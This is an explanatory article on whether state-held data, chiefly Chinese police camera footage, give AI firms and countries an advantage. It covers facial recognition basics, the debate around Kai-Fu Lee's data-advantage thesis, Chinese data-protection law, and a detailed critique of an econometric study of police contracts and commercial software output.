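# Government data access and national AI capability

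## What government data are and why they might matter for AI

Government data are data that state bodies collect or control, whether or not companies may use them. They include video from street cameras, health and school records, tax files, census returns, identity photographs and satellite images. These data drew new attention in the 2010s because machine learning, the dominant method in artificial intelligence, builds software from examples, and in several fields the state holds the most examples.

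Most of the research concerns China. Its police bought cameras and facial recognition software on a very large scale, and economists found that companies with police contracts in heavily surveilled places later released more commercial software. Many commentators have concluded from this that a state which watches its population closely will also lead the world in AI, but whether that follows depends a good deal on the kind of AI.

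### Learning to recognise a face

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, developers take an example for which they already know the right answer, run it through the function and measure how far the output is from that answer. An optimisation procedure then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After millions of repetitions, the function gives good answers on the training examples and, if training has gone well, on new examples that resemble them. Whatever rule the model uses to tell one face from another comes from the training examples and is stored in the parameters, rather than being written by developers.

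The US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides a face recognition algorithm into three parts. A detector finds the face in an image, which the software then crops and shrinks, often to a square of 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations, turns the square into a list of numbers called a template. A comparator then computes a similarity score for two templates. One method treats each template as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and measures the angle between the two arrows. The smaller the angle, the more alike the faces. The score is not a probability, and each developer uses its own scale.

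Systems use the score in two ways, which the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) calls verification and identification. Verification compares one face with one record, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification compares one face with many records, as when police search a database for an unknown suspect. Identification is more demanding because each comparison is another chance for a false match. Suppose a system wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. That error rate hardly matters for a phone lock, but it produces about a dozen false candidates in a search through 12 million records.

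Facial recognition works well with good photographs. The National Academies report that the leading algorithms of 2023, searching 12 million police mugshots, return the right entry 99.9 per cent of the time. Faces in street footage are harder to match. In one demonstration, researchers put a photograph of the convicted Boston Marathon bomber among 12 million mugshots and searched with images from the 2013 investigation. Ten algorithms ranked him first when given an image with some blur and a covered chin, but every algorithm failed with another image that was blurred, in shadow and shot from above.

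Two pictures of one person can differ more, pixel by pixel, than pictures of two strangers in the same light. The network has to learn which differences to ignore (pose, lighting, expression, age, a scarf) and which to keep. Developers label each training image with the person's identity, and training makes templates of the same person more similar and those of different people less similar. With a single photograph per person, the data contain almost nothing about how a face changes when the head turns, and adding more people doesn't fix this, so developers want many images of the same people from different angles.

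Researchers at Facebook showed the value of such data in 2014. They trained a network on three to five million photographs of 4,030 people, with 800 to 1,200 of each person, and greatly improved on the accuracy of earlier methods. The National Academies describe the ideal collection as having millions of people, thousands of varied images of each, and correct labels. Buying such a collection is expensive, so many researchers gathered faces from the web instead. Their institutions have since withdrawn several of those databases over privacy and ethical concerns.

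### What states hold and companies lack

According to *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), the main economic study of the Chinese case, facial recognition firms need "video streams of faces from different angles", which Chinese public security agencies (police and domestic security bodies) collect. A city's cameras, for example, record the same commuters day after day, at different heights and in different weather.

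Raw video lacks labels, but a training label only has to mark two images as showing the same person, not name them. Software that tracks a face from frame to frame can produce such labels within a clip. Matching that face to footage from another camera or another month requires human annotators or a register of identity photographs, and the state also has such a register. Not every supplier gets to train on such material. According to the National Academies, developers rarely train their models on data from the place where the system will run. Police footage is therefore an unusual asset for a company that obtains it.

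Beraja and colleagues name health care, education and basic science as other fields where governments have more data than companies do, or data with no private equivalent. A state can compel people to answer a census or file a tax return. It also runs many of the schools and hospitals that generate records, and pays for surveys of the earth and sky that no customer has ordered. But companies hold data that most governments do not routinely collect, such as searches, purchases and the photographs people post. The case for government data is strongest where companies cannot get similar data any other way.

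Data also differ from most other things a government might give a company because they are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of them does not leave less for others. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti 2019, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020) gives a kilogram of rice and an hour of an accountant's time as examples of rival goods. Any number of firms can train on the same million labelled images at once without using them up.

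The simplest model in that paper shows why this matters. A firm's output is Y = D^η × L, where L is the firm's labour, D is the data it can use and η is a positive number expressing how much data matter. If ten firms with separate datasets of equal size pool them, D rises tenfold for each firm and its output rises by a factor of 10^η, without any firm hiring more workers or giving anything up. If η were 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, the gain would be about 26 per cent. The formula is chosen for convenience, and Jones and Tonetti allow that the returns to data may have a ceiling, but they suspect that sharing would still be beneficial if they did.

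Data are nonrival, but their owner can still restrict access to them. An owner can encrypt a dataset and monitor who uses it, and Jones and Tonetti think big datasets may be easier to keep from others than ideas, which engineers take with them when they change jobs. Firms have a reason to hoard data, since data they sell to a competitor may help the competitor replace them. Governments also choose whether to share their data, but for different reasons. A ministry can give the same footage to one contractor, give it to every company in the country, or withhold it. The size of a state's archive is therefore a poor guide to what its companies can do with it. Beraja and colleagues, for example, describe surveillance video in China that a firm can access only by winning a contract.

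### The "new Saudi Arabia" and its critics

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who ran Google's business in China before becoming a venture capitalist, did much to popularize the belief that China has a data advantage. Lee's book *AI Superpowers* (2018) reached number six on the New York Times bestseller list, according to The Wire China. Its best-known line was that if data is the new oil, "China is the new Saudi Arabia."

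The slogan rested on an argument about the stage AI had reached. Research had produced one great breakthrough, deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on very large datasets, and by 2018 the method was public. Fortune (2018) reported Lee's conclusion that AI was moving from an "Age of Discovery", which favours brilliant researchers, to an "Age of Implementation", in which competent engineers are enough and access to data matters most. In a Council on Foreign Relations talk, *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, Lee roughly estimated that a Chinese company might have three to four times as many users as its American equivalent, and three to four times as much detail about each, because people in China used their phones to pay, get food and travel. Multiplied together, those figures made roughly a tenfold lead in data.

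Lee's claim was narrower than the version that later circulated. Lee based the tenfold figure on app and payment records, which belong to the companies that run the apps, and not on police files or street cameras. Lee also qualified the claim by saying that the United States would probably lead if there were another breakthrough on the scale of deep learning, since by Lee's count it had ten times as many of the very best experts.

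In his 2018 Atlantic essay *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI's biggest effect might be on the relative efficiency of democracies and dictatorships. By mid-2019, a common claim in American foreign policy circles was that privacy rules handicapped the United States, while China could feed all its surveillance data into ever more powerful AI systems.

Sceptics replied that summer, most systematically Matt Sheehan in *Much Ado About Data* (2019), published by MacroPolo, the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. Sheehan objected to treating data as a single quantity and compared China and the United States on five dimensions.

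| Dimension | What it covers | Ahead in 2019, in Sheehan's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Number of users and records | Neither |
| Depth | How much of each person's behaviour the data capture | China |
| Quality | Accuracy, and consistent digital storage | United States |
| Diversity | Range of people, languages and settings | United States |
| Access | Ability to obtain data, especially from public spaces | China |

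The United States and China tie on quantity despite China's larger population. Facebook had 2.3 billion users worldwide, while the Chinese messaging service WeChat had 1.1 billion. On diversity, Sheehan pointed out that an algorithm trained on a billion Chinese faces might perform poorly in Ethiopia or Norway.

Government data matter most directly for access, where Sheehan largely agreed with the popular view. Chinese cities were giving firms such as Alibaba their camera streams, and facial recognition start-ups working with the police were taking in hundreds of millions of face scans. But many of the cameras had no AI software, and many of those that did could not store their data properly or combine them with other systems. Official records had problems too. A smog early-warning system trained on inaccurate pollution figures would learn faulty correlations. Sheehan called the whole assessment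 relatively subjective and asked readers to suggest ways to measure it.

Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, worried more about how the belief that China had a data advantage was affecting American law. In June 2019 she had co-written a paper called "The Myth of China's Big AI Advantage". The South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* quotes its warning that legislators might drop privacy bills for fear of falling behind. Sacks added that computing power, talent and the kind of data available might matter as much as the volume of data. Her concern about privacy law was reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether the advantage was real.

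Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and James Waldo, a computer scientist, made the technical objection in *AI Can Thrive in Open Societies*, published in *Foreign Policy*. They noted that a face recognition system trained only on white men will do badly on everyone else, however many white men the dataset contains. Data have to be relevant and varied in the right ways, and beyond some point better algorithms help more than additional data. Their main example was the board game go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from an enormous number of human games, while its successor AlphaZero used none and learned by playing against itself.

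Sheehan used a similar example, but it is weaker than it looks because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a computer can generate as many useful games as developers need. No comparable simulator can predict how a particular stranger's face will look under a street lamp next winter. Schneier and Waldo partly concede this, noting that an abstract training process suits abstract games. Their broader point, that the amount of data alone does not determine who has the better system, does not depend on the example.

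Neither side had measured the effect of government data, and the AI industry they were arguing about soon changed. Lee, Sheehan and Schneier had in mind systems that each did one job, such as recommending products or recognising faces. By May 2023, when the economist Stephen Roach returned to Lee's thesis in a column, the field centred on large language models, which learn from great quantities of text. Roach thought they put China's leadership in a dilemma, because such models benefit from the free flow of ideas.

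### Three claims that need separate evidence

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from running together three different claims about what government data do.

The company claim is that a firm that gains access to government data develops more or better products than it would without them. To test this, a researcher needs firms that are alike except in the data they received, and a record of what they produced afterwards. Showing that contractors do well is not enough, because winning a contract also brings money, a reputation and useful contacts.

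The industry claim is that such gains add up to a national industry able to compete. This does not follow from the company claim, because a favoured firm may grow by taking customers from another firm in the same country, which gains the nation little. Its products may also sell only at home, or only while the police keep buying. Testing the industry claim therefore requires different evidence: sales, exports, profits, accuracy in independent tests, and whether the firms survive.

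Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage*, a 2022 article on research by David Yang and colleagues, shows how easily the two claims can be confused. It reports that authoritarian states may have an "inherent and decisive advantage" over liberal democracies in facial recognition. But the comparison it describes is between Chinese firms whose police contracts came with many cameras and Chinese firms whose contracts came with few. That comparison can show whether the data helped the firms that got them, but not how those firms would have fared against rivals in a country with different laws, customers and sources of data.

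The most ambitious claim, the frontier claim, is that government data put a country ahead in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021) come close to it in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*. They cite the work on Chinese firms in developing a hypothesis about which country will lead in AI as a whole, and expect the outcome to depend on whether large datasets or new ideas matter more in the coming decade. They present this only as a hypothesis, and they weigh the harm that censorship does to research against the benefit of surveillance data. But training a network to recognise commuters does not teach it to write software or prove theorems. Evidence for the frontier claim would have to show that governments hold material which developers of general-purpose models need and cannot get elsewhere, and that a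 shortage of it is what holds them back. Lee did not make this claim in 2018, when he told his audience in New York that deep learning worked in one domain at a time, "but not broad intelligence".

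## How a police contract can lead to a commercial product

The claim that police contracts help firms build commercial products depends on several steps. Police collect video of faces and hire a firm to analyse it, and the firm trains an algorithm on the video. The firm then reuses the data or the algorithm in software for private customers. There is good evidence for the cameras, the contracts and the products, but much less for what the firm's engineers do with police data. Chinese law on that work has also become stricter.

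### Cameras, identity records and the tender

Fortune (2020), drawing on research by the online magazine ChinaFile, describes Xiqiao, a city of roughly 300,000 people in southern China. Officials there have installed more than 1,700 cameras since 2006, or about one for every 175 residents. About 300 of the cameras have facial recognition. A national project called Sharp Eyes aimed to cover every street corner, park and station in the country and combine the data on one central platform.

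Video can show that the same person passed two cameras, but police need identity records to identify that person. Human Rights Watch (2017) reported that Chinese authorities wanted to connect databases across departments and levels of government, and to add data from private sources. Beraja and colleagues reason that, because China has a national identity card system, local police forces probably have access to similar collections of photographs labeled with names. They differ much more in how much video they have, so the study uses cameras to measure how much data a contract offers.

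Police forces hire firms to process this material, and the contract sets out what the system must do. On 29 August 2018, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang, in China's far north-east, signed such a contract with an AI firm to "increase the capacity of its identity information collection system". The firm had to supply a facial recognition system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

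Beraja and colleagues describe those images as data the firm gets access to. That is a reasonable inference, since the firm has to make its system work on them, but the figure is only a capacity specification and doesn't show what kind of images they were. Thirty million images could be one photograph each of 30 million people, which would be useful as a register to search but poor for training. They could also be a thousand images each of 30,000 people, which would be excellent for training and cover about seven times as many people as the collection Facebook used in 2014.

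### From the police station to the shop

Beraja and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical firm that supplies facial recognition to a city police department. The firm gets street video and possibly photographs labelled with names. It can use this data to train a tracking algorithm, which matches faces across video feeds, or a detection algorithm, which matches a face in a video to a database of people. Later it uses the same data, or a base algorithm trained on it, to build a separate product for retailers that want to follow shoppers through their stores and predict what they will buy.

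The two jobs have a lot in common. A shop also has several cameras, awkward angles and people who look away. Because the network only turns a face into a template for comparison, it can handle people who were not in its training data. The developer can therefore replace the police register with the shop's own list of members or recent visitors. If the network does badly under shop lighting, the developer can fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller set of images from shops. The developer still has to write the parts that only a retailer wants, such as software that links visits to purchases.

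Economists call the savings from using one input in several products economies of scope. SenseTime, a large Chinese computer vision company, sells a platform called SenseFoundry for city management and another, SenseFoundry Enterprise, for companies. In *To Create A Better AI-Empowered Future Through Innovation*, the company says its businesses share an infrastructure of computing power, algorithms and platforms. Police work could help commercial work in this kind of firm, although the shared infrastructure is not evidence that SenseTime used police footage in the commercial version.

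Police contracts also draw staff and capital away from commercial work. An engineer who spends a year on a police system can't spend that year on retail software. The resulting loss of commercial output is called crowding out.

### A model of the gains and losses

Beraja and colleagues set out the two forces in a simple model of a firm that already has a government contract. One production function gives its output of commercial software:

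qc = Fc(dg, dp, s, nc; X, C)

A matching function gives its output of government software:

qg = Fg(dg, dp, s, ng; X, C)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| qc, qg | Output of commercial software and of government software |
| Fc, Fg | The functions that turn inputs into each kind of software |
| dg | Government data that come with the contract |
| dp | Private data available to the firm |
| s | Other shareable inputs, such as data management software and routines for handling large datasets |
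| nc, ng | Non-shareable inputs, such as staff and equipment, assigned to commercial and to government work |
| X | Characteristics of the firm, such as its underlying productivity |
| C | Characteristics of the contract other than its data, such as the political connections it brings |

The quantities dg, dp and s are the same in both functions because the firm can still use a dataset or a storage program for retail work after using it for the police. Staff and equipment have separate symbols because the firm must divide them between the two uses.

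Now take two identical firms whose contracts differ only in the amount of government data, so that X and C are fixed. Write Δdg for the extra data one of them receives, and Δ before any other symbol for the resulting difference in that quantity. The difference in commercial output per unit of extra data is:

Δqc/Δdg = ∂Fc/∂dg + (∂Fc/∂dp × Δdp/Δdg) + (∂Fc/∂s × Δs/Δdg) + (∂Fc/∂nc × Δnc/Δdg)

The first term, the direct effect, is the commercial output that one more unit of government data adds when every other input stays the same. It is positive if the firm can share the data, or an algorithm trained on them, between its products. Each remaining term is an indirect effect, equal to the usefulness of another input multiplied by the amount that input changes when government data increase.

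Private data normally reduce the contract's total effect on commercial products. In the model, private and government data are substitutes, so a firm with plenty of police video collects or buys less data of its own. Shareable inputs, such as tools for managing large datasets, increase the total effect if the firm learns to use them on police data and then applies them elsewhere. Engineers' time is not shareable, so the effect shrinks if the larger police archive takes engineers away from commercial projects.

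The total effect is positive when the direct effect and the gain in shareable inputs outweigh the losses. It can be zero when police data only replace equally useful private data and nothing else changes. It is negative when the firm moves enough staff and capital out of commercial work. A firm might still sensibly accept such a contract because the police pay for the government software.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are two firms and a contract that comes in two versions, identical except that one offers ten more units of government data. Firm A is large and already handles big archives with little manual work. Firm B is small and has to move most of its engineers to the police project. For both firms, over three years, each unit of government data adds 0.3 commercial products, each unit of private data adds 0.2, each new data management tool adds 0.5, and each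 engineer adds 0.4.

| Effect of the extra data on commercial products | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect: ten more units of government data | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Private data: A acquires two units fewer, B five fewer | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Shareable inputs: A builds two tools, B one | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Non-shareable inputs: A moves two engineers, B eight | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| Total | +2.8 | −0.7 |

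The same data raise commercial output at Firm A and lower it at Firm B. Firm B's output would still rise slightly if it moved six engineers, but not if it moved seven. It could avoid the loss by hiring, perhaps with the money from the contract. The model includes that money in C and holds it fixed, to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the payment.

The model describes one firm at a time, so it leaves out competitors that might lose customers to the contractor. Firms in the model get government data only through contracts, which leaves out public data that the state supplies by other means.

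In theory, access to government data could either raise or lower a firm's commercial output. In the Chinese records, contracts counted as data-rich if they came from prefectures (roughly, cities with their surroundings) with above-median surveillance cameras per person. These contracts led to about two more commercial products over three years than data-scarce ones. On average, the positive effects seem to have outweighed the negative ones.

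Beraja and colleagues also tried to separate the direct effect from the gain in shareable inputs. They found that firms released more new software for storing, transmitting and managing data after data-rich contracts, which suggests that handling police data taught them something. To test whether this learning explained the whole commercial gain, they used each firm's earlier output of such software as a sign of how much it stood to benefit, and allowed firms that had produced more to follow a different path over time. The estimated effect of the data hardly changed, and they conclude that the direct effect is important.

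That conclusion is plausible, but the test is indirect because a firm's past output of storage software is a rough measure of what its engineers learned during the contract. An engineer who has spent a year correcting errors on blurred street video may know which training methods work and which faces cause errors, without having written any storage software. In these figures, the effect of that experience could easily be mistaken for a direct effect of the data.

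### Did the firms really get the data?

The study has records of the contract, the cameras bought in the prefecture and the software registered afterwards, but not of an engineer opening police footage, training a network on it or copying anything into a retail product. Beraja and colleagues write that the firm "implicitly receives access" to the data.

Some testimony supports this account. In 2019 the founder of a leading Chinese AI company said, "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us." The founder was in a position to know, so this is useful evidence that firms obtained government data of some kind. But it does not show that the data included police video or that the firm reused the data commercially. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, is also quoted as saying that government agencies controlled 80 per cent of the country's data. That figure shows why firms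 would want access, but not that they got it.

However, the National Academies found that developers rarely train on local data, so a vendor may well train its algorithm elsewhere, install it on police computers and receive only payment in return. For such a firm, a bigger camera network would make the engineering harder without providing new training data.

Available evidence on storage suggests that the video usually stayed in official systems. In 2018 Nanjing's video office (南京市视频办) issued a technical guide for the city's public security cameras, built around a dedicated government video network and a platform for sharing footage. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times review of procurement documents, China's older camera network sent footage to central data centres for processing. Contractors therefore probably did much of their work inside systems that officials controlled.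 Engineers with access to such a system could train or adjust an algorithm there without copying files out, though they might still copy some.

The most helpful evidence would be contract terms showing whether vendors had permission to train on the footage, and records from the computers showing whether they did. Without either, the study supports only the narrower claim that firms working for police with more cameras later released more commercial software. It presents access to data as the most convincing explanation.

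### What Chinese law permits

The contracts in the study date from 2013 to 2019, before most of the current rules existed. The first draft of national rules on public video surveillance, published in November 2016, would have barred institutions and individuals from obtaining private information from the footage, according to Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese news site. Progress then stalled for years, though some cities had their own rules in the meantime. When the Ministry of Public Security released an updated draft, Sixth Tone reported, officials acknowledged in a statement that existing legislation lacked specific provisions for managing public video systems.

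The current laws therefore don't show whether firms reused police data in the 2010s, though on paper they are fairly strict about such reuse now.

Under Article 26 of the National People's Congress's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), operators of cameras and identification equipment in public places may use the images and identification data only to maintain public security, unless each person gives separate consent. Other articles class biometric information as sensitive and require a specific purpose and strict protection for its use. Article 47 requires processors to erase personal information once its purpose has been achieved. On a plain reading, a firm that trained a shopper-tracking product on identifiable street video without consent would break Article 26. The law also applies to state bodies, which may not go beyond what their statutory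 duties require.

The *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), translated by DigiChina, addresses contractors more directly. Under Article 40, firms that build or maintain systems for state authorities, or store or process government data for them, must not retain, use, disclose or pass on the data "without authorization". An agency could therefore approve reuse, but Article 38 requires authorities to keep personal information confidential, and an agency's permission would not obviously remove the purpose limit in the Personal Information Protection Law.

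Since April 2025, the State Council's *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025) have also governed police video in particular. Under Article 19, firms that design, build, inspect or maintain these systems must keep the video confidential, may not use it for anything unrelated to the work they were hired to do, and may not keep or process it without authorization. The ban on unrelated use has no exception for authorized cases, so it is stricter than Article 40 of the Data Security Law. Operators must store footage for at least 30 days and then delete whatever has served its purpose, unless another law sets a different period. A firm that wants footage of the same commuters in summer and winter would need someone to keep it for much longer.

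Enforcement is a weaker point. Article 24 makes public security agencies responsible for inspecting how organisations build and use these systems, so in many of the relevant contracts the inspector would belong to the same branch of government as the customer. A police force that wants better software from its supplier has little reason to look hard for reuse that improves the software.

The newest rules are the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), issued jointly with the Ministry of Public Security and in force since June 2025. They are demanding for ordinary users of the technology. Facial information must normally stay inside the recognition device, and an organisation that stores the faces of 100,000 people must file details with the authorities. But Article 2 exempts the processing of facial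 information for research and development or algorithm training within mainland China. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation, calls this a loophole that allows "apparently unrestricted use". The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025), notes that the regulators changed their 2023 draft partly to avoid restricting the processing of facial information and the use of the technology too heavily.

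The exemption gives considerable freedom to a company that already holds facial images lawfully, but it does not provide access to police footage, and it applies only to these rules. The rules are based on the Personal Information Protection Law, and Article 26 of that law has no such exemption. A developer training on street video might be exempt from the storage and filing duties and still violate the law's limit on how the video may be used.

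### Keeping the algorithm and leaving the data

A firm may not need to take the data away, because the trained parameters are stored in a separate file from the training images. If a vendor trains a network on police servers and leaves with only the parameters, it still takes much of what the network learned about how pose, light and age alter a face.

The file is also easy to move. Thirty million colour images of 112 by 112 pixels take up about 1.1 terabytes without compression. A network with 50 million parameters, a size chosen for illustration, takes up about 200 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, less than 1/5,000 of that space. Companies already routinely distribute trained models without their training data. The Decoder reports that Hikvision and Huawei now sell cameras with computer vision and language models built in.

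For this reason Beraja and colleagues do not try to separate shared data from shared algorithms, and their model counts both as part of the direct effect. They acknowledge that law or technology may prevent a firm from reusing government data, but argue that commercial output would rise in much the same way if the firm could reuse the algorithm. The legal difference is considerable, because Article 40 of the Data Security Law protects government data and Article 19 of the video regulations protects video and related records, but neither mentions an algorithm trained on them. A strict official could argue that training with a retail product in mind is itself an unrelated use of the footage. A vendor could reply that it trained the network for the police, as the contract required, and deleted every image afterwards.

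A retained algorithm is still worth less than the data. If the firm later adopts a differently designed network, it cannot simply reuse the old parameters, and without the original footage it cannot train the new network in the same way. It could train the new network on the old one's outputs, a method called distillation, but some of the detail in the footage may be lost. It also cannot check the footage to find out why the system fails on a particular group of people. A firm with regular police contracts can update its algorithms with new footage, while a firm with a single contract has a product that slowly goes out of date.

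## The measured effect of data-rich police contracts

The main result of the study by Beraja and colleagues (*Review of Economic Studies*, online 2022, print 2023) is that data-rich contracts were followed by about two extra commercial products. The estimate of how much of that gain comes from the data depends on how the researchers built their records and which firms they compared.

### Assembling the records

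The list of 7,837 facial recognition AI firms comes from Tianyancha, a Chinese database built on official company records, with a few additions from the investment database PitchBook. The firms include specialists such as Yitu, camera manufacturers such as Hikvision, and a few AI units inside large technology groups such as Baidu.

The contracts come from the Ministry of Finance's procurement database, which holds 2,997,105 contracts from 2013 to 2019, covering every level of government. Public security agencies awarded 410,510 of them. Beraja and colleagues define these agencies broadly, including police departments, border control, domestic security units and offices that run "smart city" systems. They report that 28,023 of the public security contracts involved at least one firm on their list.

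That last figure is doubtful. In their 2020 working paper, Beraja and colleagues also give 26,200 as the number of matched contracts of every kind, and a summary table lists only 10,677 of them under public security. One kind of contract cannot outnumber the total, so either one figure is wrong or the two cover different things. This probably has little effect on the main estimates, because they use only each firm's first contract. Later contracts depend on how well the firm did in the first one.

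The study measures output by counting the software registrations that Chinese firms must file with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology for new products and major upgrades. As a check, the researchers compared their data with the stock market prospectus of Megvii, a large facial recognition company, and found that the data included all 103 releases listed there.

They then classified each product by its intended customer. They labelled 13,000 products by hand from their descriptions and used nine-tenths of these to train a recurrent neural network, a model that reads text in sequence. The network classed a "visual recognition system for smart retail" as commercial, for example, and a system for monitoring main roads in a smart city as government software. Products with no clear customer went into a general category, which is not counted in the commercial total. They also sorted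 products by function to identify AI software, video-based AI, and ordinary programs for storing and moving data. On the remaining tenth of the labelled products, the median accuracy was 98 per cent for function but only 72 per cent for customer.

The camera measure uses 5,837 purchase contracts, an average of 77 per prefecture. For each police contract, the researchers added up the cameras the prefecture had bought up to the contract date and divided the total by its population. They classed the contract as data-rich if the result was above the median. The same prefecture can therefore issue a data-scarce contract in 2014 and, after buying more cameras, a data-rich one in 2018. Dividing by population gives higher scores to dense networks, which film the same people many times.

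### The regression

An event study lines firms up by the date of an event instead of by calendar date, and compares outcomes in each period before and after it. Here the event is a firm's first police contract. This comparison alone can't separate the effect of the data from the effects of everything else a contract brings, including money and prestige.

Beraja and colleagues therefore use triple differences to remove influences that both types of contract share. They start with the change in a firm's output after its contract, then subtract the change expected over the same months without the contract, estimated from firms that won their contracts at other times. Finally, they subtract the result for data-scarce contracts from the result for data-rich ones. This removes the effects of money and prestige, provided that both types of contract bring similar amounts of them.

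The researchers carry out all three steps in one equation:

y_it = Σ_T β1_T (T_it × Data_i) + Σ_T β2_T T_it + α_t + γ_i + ε_it

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y_it | Total number of commercial products that firm i has released by half-year t |
| T_it | A set of switches, one for each half-year before or after the firm's first contract; each equals 1 in its own half-year and 0 otherwise |
| Data_i | 1 if the first contract was data-rich, 0 if it was data-scarce |
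| β2_T | Change in output, T half-years from the contract, for a firm with a data-scarce contract |
| β1_T | Additional change for a firm with a data-rich contract |
| α_t | Anything that affects all firms in half-year t, such as a national AI subsidy |
| γ_i | Anything permanent about firm i, such as a talented founder |
| ε_it | Variation that the other terms do not explain |

The change for a firm with a data-scarce contract is β2_T, since Data_i is zero, and the total change for a firm with a data-rich contract is β1_T + β2_T. The coefficient of interest is the difference between them, β1_T, which is the data premium. All changes are relative to the half-year just before the contract. The researchers' margins of error allow for correlated outcomes among subsidiaries of the same parent company.

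The method assumes that firms with data-rich contracts would have grown at the same pace as firms with data-scarce ones if both had received equal data. It does not require police to award contracts at random.

### Two more products in three years

The published estimates, rounded to one decimal place, are as follows.

| Time since first contract | Commercial: data-scarce contract | Commercial: data premium | Government: data-scarce contract | Government: data premium |
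|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same half-year | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 1 year | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 18 months | 3.1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 2½ years | 4.9 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 years | 5.8 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

Three years after a contract, a firm's commercial output is higher than the equation would otherwise predict, by 5.8 products if the contract was data-scarce and 7.7 if it was data-rich. The data premium is therefore 1.9 products (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9), or about a quarter of the rise after a data-rich contract.

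The premium grows unevenly. It falls by half between 12 and 18 months, but this drop is probably noise, since each estimate has a standard error of about 0.5. The premium becomes large only in the third year. Firms may need time to turn footage into a product, which would explain some delay.

Firms whose first contract came from a public security agency had released an average of 9.4 commercial products before the contract, so 1.9 extra products is a rise of 20.2 per cent, as Beraja and colleagues report. Their percentage for government software is harder to reproduce. They describe 2.9 extra products as a rise of 51.9 per cent, which implies a base of about 5.6, but their summary table gives an average of 7.8 government products before the contract, which would make the rise 37 per cent. They may have divided by the wrong figure, since 5.6 is also the rise they report in government software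 after a data-scarce contract.

Commercial and government output rose together. Commercial output rose even after data-scarce contracts, so the larger rise after data-rich contracts does not merely reflect less crowding out of commercial work.

In *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, a commentary on a draft of the study, the economist Matilde Bombardini (2021) found the two patterns almost too similar, noting that commercial software rose nearly as much as government software and just as soon, as if firms could reuse everything at once. The draft put the premium at about one product, or 10 per cent, which Bombardini already thought very large. In the published version, the government premium is clearly bigger, but the timing is still close.

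### The rise that all contractors share

Three-quarters of the rise in commercial output follows police contracts of either type. This share is much harder to interpret because the timing of a firm's first contract is not random. Suppose a firm raises money and hires engineers both to bid for police work and to build retail software. The retail software would appear in the regression as an effect of the contract.

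In the table, commercial output is already 0.9 products higher in the half-year when a firm receives the contract. Few firms could win a contract, get access to video, train a network and register a retail product that quickly, so some of the growth had probably begun for other reasons.

Because firms win contracts at different dates, a regression of this kind partly uses earlier winners as the comparison group for later ones. If the earlier winners are still growing because of their own contracts, the regression subtracts some of that growth from the estimated effect. Beraja and colleagues checked for this by giving firms without contracts 1,000 times their normal weight, so that they dominated the comparison, and the data premium persisted.

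The premium is more credible than the shared rise because a firm's reasons for seeking police work at a particular moment should apply to both types of contract. But the premium measures only the benefit of having more data. Police in a prefecture with few cameras still have some video and a register of photographs, and whatever firms gained from these is part of the shared rise.

### Other explanations for the premium

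Firms with data-rich contracts already differed from firms with data-scarce ones at the start. On average, they were founded in 2007 rather than 2010, had $35.3 million in capital rather than $19.9 million, and had released 27 software products rather than 21. In the working paper's sample, provincial or higher authorities also issued 42 per cent of first data-rich contracts, compared with 27 per cent of first data-scarce ones.

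The article presents most of its tests of other explanations as graphs and concludes that they don't change the result. The 2020 working paper by Beraja and colleagues gives numbers for many of these tests, and the numbers vary more than that conclusion suggests.

| Test | Commercial data premium after three years | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 0.55 |
| Controlling for the firm's earlier commercial output | 1.1 | 0.50 |
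| Controlling for the wording of the contract | 1.1 | 0.57 |
| Controlling for local GDP | 2.6 | 0.55 |
| Controlling for contract wording and size, local GDP, and firm size and age | 1.8 | 0.57 |
| Only subsidiaries whose parent already had a government contract | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| Leaving out Beijing and Shanghai | 1.1 | 0.40 |
| Only firms working outside their home province | 2.7 | 0.64 |

All of these estimates are positive, so the existence of a premium does not depend on one choice of method. Its size does.

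#### Stronger firms

The premium may arise because better firms win better contracts. The term γ_i removes any permanent advantage a firm has, but not a tendency to grow faster. Beraja and colleagues therefore combine a firm's age, capital, funding rounds and earlier software output into a productivity index, and let firms with different scores follow different paths over time. This barely changes the premium, which is also about the same size for firms above and below the median score.

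Controlling for earlier commercial output alone makes more difference, cutting the premium from 1.9 to 1.1, or by about 40 per cent. The working paper describes controls of this kind as reducing the effect "only slightly", which understates the change. The index may obscure this change because it combines earlier output with three other, less predictive traits.

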